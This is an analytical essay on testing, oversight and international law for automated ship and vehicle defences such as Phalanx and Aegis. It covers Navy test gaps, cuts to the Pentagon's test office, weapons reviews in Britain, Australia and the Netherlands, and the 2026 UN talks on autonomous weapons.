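AI can affect conventional launchers too, because programmers may use it to write the launchers' code. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports on an instruction, in effect since September, that requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Developers must treat such code as "unverified input", remain accountable for it and record which models they used. This is a useful safeguard, but a reviewer approving large amounts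 of plausible code may miss a subtle fault for the same reasons that a sailor may miss a wrong track.

### Do testers ever treat a group of ships as one system?

The Navy has tested parts of its networks at sea for decades, including trials of the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) with 11 units. But the public record contains no full operational test in which software automatically assigned and fired the weapons of a group of ships against a large raid.

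The Navy has repeatedly delayed the most relevant planned test, a demonstration that ships with the Ship Self-Defense System could work together as a force. The test was in a plan approved in 2018, but by 2024 the Navy had not conducted it and intended to move it to a later version of the software. Operational tests of that version were due to start in fiscal year 2027. It makes major changes to engagement rules and to how the software schedules weapons, so earlier test results would not establish how it behaves when ships work together.

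Recent network tests have been smaller. USS Chosin's exercises in March 2025 included tracking with one other ship, USS Mustin. DOT&E reported earlier that the Navy tested CEC aboard a Zumwalt destroyer in December 2023 but did not operationally test it on Aegis ships that fiscal year. These tests can show whether two ships share a track correctly, but not what happens when ten ships lose some of their messages and all have to decide which of them should fire.

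The gap exists partly because the Navy has only one uncrewed test ship, so it can't stage a close-range attack on a whole group. Funding is also an obstacle. Each shipbuilding programme pays for most of its own testing, and GAO found that programmes had little incentive to fund simulation tools that would mainly benefit others. A test of the whole group would face the same problem, since it would benefit every programme but no single programme would be responsible for it.

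Simulation is the most practical way to fill the gap. DOT&E has called for a shared simulation of air defence that combines the sensors, weapons and command networks of several services. The Navy could check the simulation against live exercises in which ships track real aircraft and the software decides when it would fire, with the weapons disabled. Testers could then cut data links, delay messages and insert false tracks without endangering anyone.

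The directive requires realistic testing of each weapon system. Whether this covers a group depends on what officials count as the system. If they test each ship's launcher separately and treat the software that links them as communications equipment, every part could pass without anyone testing them together.

### Pressure on the test office

DOT&E has power over large programmes. It approves the test plans for systems on its oversight list, which numbered 173 in September 2025. During that fiscal year it rejected one test plan and one broader test strategy because neither included the resources to show that its simulations were sound. The office also decides what further tests a software change needs under several of the directive's rules on retesting.

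The Pentagon proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds in its fiscal year 2027 budget request, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would add to the office's work by making it responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions.

Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reported a watchdog's finding that staff cuts meant weapons were already reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability. An undocumented fault is worse for a crew than a known one because they can't plan around it. A captain who knows that a launcher confuses drones with helicopters, for example, can require approval before it fires at either.

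The Pentagon then stopped publishing its weapons test reports, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026), published in August. The Pentagon said its cuts to the testing office would save money, while critics warned of costly mistakes. The public reports already left out detailed accounts of a ship's weaknesses, which are legitimately kept secret because they would help an enemy. For example, the reports disclosed that eight of nine tests had not happened, but not which missiles might get through.

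Officials and Congress could still receive classified findings, but outsiders would lose their main way of learning whether the Navy had carried out the Ford's missing missile tests or replaced the test ship. This loss matters especially for systems exempt from senior review, because the case for exempting them rests partly on the claim that ordinary testing is thorough.

### The counter-drone memos

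Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's memos of September and November 2026 require officials to record delays to counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction", which puts pressure on the other checks too. The September memo was mainly about defending bases and other sites in the United States, so it may have little effect on a destroyer at sea. It is more likely to affect a counter-drone gun on a vehicle that guards a base.

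The September memo also makes the Pentagon's counter-drone task force a central store for technical data, hazard assessments and approved safety measures, Vincent reported. This could save a lot of time if two services want the same gun, since the second would not have to start its safety analysis from scratch. But a weapon's hazards also depend on where people use it, so an assessment from an empty desert range would be a poor guide to the risks at a crowded airfield or on a ship's deck with helicopters nearby.

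The memo also calls for shortening cybersecurity approvals from months to days or weeks for systems that have already passed testing. That is reasonable if forces will use the tested version, but riskier if engineers have since changed the software or connected it to a new network.

Under the November version, services send completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser, whereas the September version named a deputy general counsel. The new text also drops a line about coordinating a "fielding review" with that deputy. The Pentagon gave Vincent no explanation. The change may be purely administrative, because according to a footnote, the revision removes references to the deputy's post, and the directive still requires a legal review. But the adviser who now passes on the reviews works for an organisation whose job is to deliver counter-drone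 weapons quickly.

Recording the risks of delay is useful, since a slow review can leave people undefended. But officials may see only one side of the decision, because a reviewer who holds back a gun for two weeks to investigate a wrong shot creates a reportable risk, while one who approves it at once does not. Military Standard 882E provides some balance by requiring an official to formally accept the remaining risk. If the gun later hits a friendly helicopter, investigators should be able to learn who accepted that risk and what they knew about it.

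## What do other governments and international law require?

Most states must by law review new weapons before using them, and every force that fires a weapon in war must follow the law of targeting. Neither requirement bans automatic defences for ships and vehicles. Governments have also spent more than ten years at the United Nations discussing special rules for autonomous weapons. In September 2026 they agreed on a description of such weapons that probably covers many existing ship defences, but they have not agreed on binding limits.

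### The duty to review new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies when a member state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use "in some or all circumstances". The duty covers weapons a state buys as well as those it designs itself, so a navy that buys a foreign gun cannot rely on the seller's review alone.

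More than 170 states have joined the Protocol. The United States has not, and reviews its weapons under its own policy. Israel, which developed Trophy and Iron Fist, has not joined either. Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, long after the Royal Navy first fitted the Phalanx, so the treaty duty applied only to later weapons and to upgrades large enough to count as new weapons.

Article 36 does not specify who should carry out the review, when they should finish or what test results they need, and it does not require the state to publish the outcome. Only a minority of members have publicly described a regular review process, so outsiders usually cannot tell whether anyone examined a gun's automatic mode separately from the gun itself.

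The words "in some or all circumstances" let reviewers attach conditions. They might approve automatic fire on the open sea but require human approval near a busy airport. Such a condition is useful only if it reaches the captain who writes the engagement rules.

### How targeting law applies to defensive fire

The Protocol defines an attack as violence against an adversary "whether in offence or in defence". Launching an interceptor at an incoming missile can therefore be an attack in the legal sense, and three rules apply:

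- Distinction: forces may aim only at military targets.
- Proportionality: they must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- Precautions: they must take practical steps to verify the target and reduce harm to civilians.

The Protocol's detailed rules on protecting civilians mainly cover attacks that affect people on land. Customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states, largely governs a ship firing at an aircraft over open water, and it contains the same three principles.

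An anti-ship missile is clearly a military target, and destroying it over an empty sea endangers no civilians. The law does not require a person to examine each missile if the commander has good reason to expect the system to engage only missiles. The commander then makes most of the legal judgements when setting the system's rules and switching it on.

The first hard case is a civilian aircraft on a threatening course. Suppose an airliner 60 km away flies straight towards a warship at 230 metres a second and does not answer the radio. It would take over four minutes to arrive, so the crew have time to find out more. Silence and a straight course do not make it a military target. A captain who allowed automatic fire at every silent aircraft would have trouble showing that he had taken reasonable precautions. Limiting automatic fire to very low, very fast objects would be much easier to justify.

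The law judges a commander on the information reasonably available at the time, so a mistaken attack is not always a violation. This leaves difficult questions about available information that nobody used, such as the correct altitude on USS Vincennes's consoles before the ship shot down an Iranian airliner. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice over the shootdown, but the two governments settled in 1996, before the court ruled.

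An airliner can lose its protection if someone uses it as a weapon, but its passengers are still civilians, so the proportionality rule applies. An automatic system that measures only speed and course cannot judge whether shooting the airliner down would be proportionate.

The second hard case is an interception over a crowded street. Suppose a rocket flies towards an armoured vehicle with ten civilians nearby. Each civilian has a 1 per cent chance of injury if the vehicle fires its interceptor, and a 5 per cent chance if the rocket explodes against the vehicle. Firing causes 0.1 injuries on average and prevents 0.5, so the civilians are safer if the threat is real. If the system also fires at false targets, civilians are safer on average only if more than one firing in five stops a rocket that would have exploded against the vehicle.

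Proportionality compares the expected civilian harm with the military advantage, which here is saving the vehicle and its crew, so it differs somewhat from this sum. Lawyers can disagree about how to count the civilians whom the interception protects. The commander also has to decide before any rocket appears. If the street is full, the commander might put one side of the system on standby or take another route as a precaution.

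### Britain, Australia and the Netherlands

All three countries belong to the Protocol, and none has a direct equivalent of the US exemption for defending crewed platforms.

In Britain, military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre review new weapons. They advise during purchasing and complete their review before the weapon enters service. In 2024 the ministry added rules for AI in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936). These apply to systems that use AI, from planning to disposal, and make named senior officials responsible for the AI's ethical risks. They may not cover an older gun whose computer selects targets by fixed rules.

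In its 2023 report *Proceed with Caution*, a House of Lords committee urged the UK government to adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapons. It suggested defining a "fully" autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage targets with lethal force without further interaction with an operator. The government declined to adopt a definition in its reply. It had previously argued that a narrow one could quickly become outdated.

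The Lords' definition might have covered the Royal Navy's Phalanx gun. That would have been awkward for British governments, which have maintained that the country has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop any. The gun might fall outside the definition when it shoots at missiles, because destroying a missile need not involve lethal force. That argument is much weaker if the gun may also fire automatically at crewed aircraft.

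Australia's Department of Defence has its own lawyers review weapons before they enter service. In 2019 Australia submitted a paper to UN talks describing a "system of control" for autonomous weapons, in which humans exercise control through a series of measures that includes design, testing, legal review, training, orders for a particular mission and an evaluation afterwards. This supports the view that a captain exercises control by setting rules in advance. However, in a long series of controls, the risk to friendly aircraft can go unchecked if each participant assumes that someone else has checked it.

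In the Netherlands, a defence ministry committee advises the minister on whether new weapons are lawful. Two official advisory bodies, one on foreign affairs and one on international law, considered autonomous weapons in 2015 and discussed the Goalkeeper, the Dutch-designed gun. They defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets matching preset criteria after a human decision to deploy it, and whose attack people cannot stop once it has begun. A Goalkeeper that a sailor can switch off during an engagement seems to fall outside this definition, although it counts as an autonomous weapon system under the US definition.

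| | Who reviews | When | Treatment of defensive systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Military lawyers | During purchasing and before service | Ordinary review, with extra rules if the system uses AI |
| Australia | Defence department lawyers | Before service, as one of several controls | Part of the same general system of control |
| Netherlands | A ministry committee that advises the minister | Before the ministry adopts the weapon | Ordinary review, but the 2015 definition may leave out guns that a crew can stop |

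Networks cause problems for all three approaches. British lawyers reviewing a missile may not review the data link that later supplies its targets. Australia's series of controls relies on one organisation being able to follow a weapon from design to use, which is difficult if an ally's ship identifies the target. The Dutch definition depends on whether people can stop an attack, but in a network the crew who notice a mistake may not control the missile.

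### What the UN talks agreed in September

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one state can block a decision. They assigned the talks to a Group of Governmental Experts, which met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and adopted its final report on 4 September.

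Paragraph 25 of the report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and technological components that operate together and can find, choose and attack a target without any action by an operator and "in a way that results in loss of life". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari considers this wording a mixed success because it leaves important questions open.

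A defensive purpose does not exclude a system from the description used by the United Nations' group of governmental experts. The group's Dutch chair said that the description depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate on 31 August. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and had not adopted them. Ireland had opposed adding the words "designed to", which it called another loophole, according to the same transcript.

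Cases in which people have chosen the specific target or group of targets are excluded. In the United Nations transcript for the following day, Norway gave the example of a particular convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road. Similarly, the chair's recorded understanding was that a system is still covered if people set only a category and the system decides which objects in it to engage. "Fast objects heading for the ship" is such a category, as it is under the US directive.

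| Defence | Likely position under paragraph 25 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx or Aegis in automatic mode | Covered | It selects targets within a category and can shoot down a crewed aircraft |
| The same systems in approval mode | Arguable | They are capable of firing without approval, but a person has chosen the specific target |
| Vehicle active protection | Unclear | It aims at rockets, but its interceptor could kill a bystander |
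| Laser that only jams a missile's sensor | Probably not covered | It does not engage the target in a lethal way |

The unclear cases partly reflect a long argument over the word "lethal". Belgium and Denmark worried that adding lethal force to the description could exclude weapons that ought to be covered, while Greece considered lethality crucial. The final wording still refers to loss of life, but the chair read it together with another part of paragraph 25, under which a system that can kill remains covered even when a particular use kills nobody. A Phalanx would therefore still be covered when it fired at an uncrewed drone.

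Delegates also disagreed about how long a person's choice of target remains good enough. Ireland argued that the operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels. Israel replied that it matters who determines the target, not when the weapon carries out that decision. The dispute hardly matters for a gun that fires within seconds, but it does for a networked interceptor. One that flies 150 km at 900 metres a second takes nearly three minutes, and a jet flying at 250 metres a second could travel about 42 km in that time.

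Being covered would not make a defence illegal. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft that the group revised again before September, proposed prohibiting systems whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. For other systems, it called for limits on targets, duration, area and the number of engagements, and for a way to deactivate the weapon in time. It also proposed that states review any modification that significantly affects how a system selects or engages targets.

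A ship's gun already meets most of these conditions. It has a short range, its crew can switch it off and its software does not rewrite its own limits. A cap on the number of engagements would be harder to accept, because a low cap could stop the gun firing halfway through a saturation attack. Ammunition already sets a practical cap, since a Phalanx holds about 1,550 rounds, enough for 15 bursts of 100.

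### When the weapon is a network

Earlier drafts described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated" combination of parts. Sari explains that this limited the description to components with a meaningful link to the weapon. A military weather station might send useful data to a missile battery, for example, but the battery can fire without it. The final text requires only that the parts operate together. The chair maintained that the meaning was essentially the same, but Sari doubts this.

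The difference matters for networked defence because the combination of radar, software and missile can change from one shot to the next. If any of ten ships can supply the radar data, run the software that selects the target or fire the missile, there are 1,000 possible combinations (10 × 10 × 10), and perhaps nobody will know in advance which one the next attack will require. Sari points out that sensors and software that are not themselves weapons could become subject to Article 36 review because they might contribute to an autonomous engagement. He considers it unclear whether states intended this.

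Lawyers could review the rules that all 1,000 combinations have to follow, such as which sources may label a track hostile and who can stop a missile in flight. Reviewing each combination separately would be pointless, but lawyers would need to repeat the review of the rules when a new type of ship, sensor or software joined the network.

A narrower description would risk covering too few systems. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation warned in an earlier session that the phrase "integrated combination" might leave out systems spread across separate components. A navy could then have avoided the rules by putting the radar, the software and the launcher on different ships.

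### The Red Cross's proposed limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has called for binding rules since 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would allow other autonomous weapons within limits. The ICRC renewed its case in a working paper on a treaty (ICRC, 2026), published in August, shortly before the group's last session.

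The table applies the limits from the 2021 position to a ship's gun and to a defence shared by several ships:

| ICRC's proposed limit | Gun defending its own ship | Defence shared by a group |
|---|---|---|
| Only targets that are military by nature | Missiles qualify, but speed and course alone do not rule out a civilian aircraft | The identification may come from another ship, and the firing crew may be unable to check it |
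| Limited duration, area and scale | The crew can enable it briefly, and it reaches about 1.5 km | It may have to run for days and cover thousands of square kilometres |
| Only situations without civilians | Practical on an empty sea, but hard in a busy strait | Some part of the area is likely to contain civilian traffic |
| Supervision, with the ability to intervene and switch off | A sailor aboard can stop the gun, though often not the first burst | The person who sees the mistake may have no control over the missile |

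Vehicle defences would have the most difficulty meeting the limit on situations of use. They would satisfy it in open desert, but a strict rule against using them near civilians would rule them out in cities. A treaty could instead allow interception near civilians if the commander has taken specified precautions. That would give civilians less certainty than a ban, but it would not leave the crew defenceless when an interception might protect everyone nearby.

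For vehicles, the supervision limit, like the US definition, leaves open whether the crew must be able to stop every shot or only prevent the next one.

### Campaigners and states that want defensive systems left out

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. In a statement, it asked states not to narrow the description of these weapons any further and to leave the exact definition for treaty negotiations. Its priority is weapons that target people, and it has been less concerned about guns such as the Phalanx.

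The coalition also wants checks on new weapons to become legal duties. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) asked states to remove wording that presented legal reviews, testing and training as additions to their legal obligations. This would make little difference to whether most members of the Protocol must conduct legal reviews, but it could make good testing and training practice mandatory.

The coalition's tolerance of existing guns is harder to extend to networked defence. Those guns seem less dangerous because each defends one place and is supervised by one crew. Software that fires the weapons of ten ships may still target only missiles, but it does so over a much larger area and with less direct supervision.

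States opposed to new rules differ on defensive systems. Türkiye, which is not a party to the Protocol, joined the September consensus with reservations. It recorded that it understands the text to allow autonomous self-protection within limits a person has already authorised, and to leave each state to conduct legal reviews under its own obligations. This reading would protect current practice on ships and vehicles. However, it is unclear whose self-protection counts when one networked ship fires on behalf of another, or which ship's captain has to authorise the limits.

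Another approach is to define autonomous weapons so narrowly that the term excludes existing defences. In 2018 China proposed limiting the term to weapons that have several features at once, including that nobody can stop them once they are activated. A supervised ship's gun would not qualify. The definition would also exclude many dangerous weapons, because a manufacturer could avoid it by adding a stop control that an operator rarely has time to use.

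Russia argues that existing law is sufficient. It told the preparatory meeting for the November conference that states should choose the specific forms of human control themselves, according to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Existing law covers an automatic gun that hits an airliner, but it does not specify how much supervision is enough or require allies who share a network to use the same standard.

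Supporters of an exemption have a good argument for onboard defence, since a poorly written treaty could force crews to approve shots they have no time to assess. But an exemption based on purpose alone would be too broad, because a government could call almost any system defensive. A safer exemption would set conditions on targets, area and supervision, which would make it closer to the Red Cross's limits than either side's public position suggests.

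### The November conference

The treaty's members met in Geneva in November 2026 for their Seventh Review Conference and had to decide what to do with the September text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) had described that text as incomplete but a sufficient basis for negotiations. Austria had complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs, but it also wanted to start negotiating a binding protocol.

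According to Løvold's critical account, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate such a protocol by 2028. He describes how the proposal was weakened on the last night. "Protocol" became "instrument", and at about 3.30 in the morning "negotiate" became "elaborate" after Russia objected. A reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was also removed.

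The members gave the expert group a mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. The Swiss president of the conference called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, out of the 128 members and others following the talks.

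No navy or army has to change an existing defence because of this decision. The description in paragraph 25 creates no new legal duty by itself, and states could still exclude certain systems, an option that the December draft expressly left open. Governments that want firmer rules sooner could negotiate a treaty outside the Convention, where Russia and the United States would have no veto. Neither country would have to join, but their allies might. A navy bound by the treaty would have to decide whether its ships could still fire automatically using American data.
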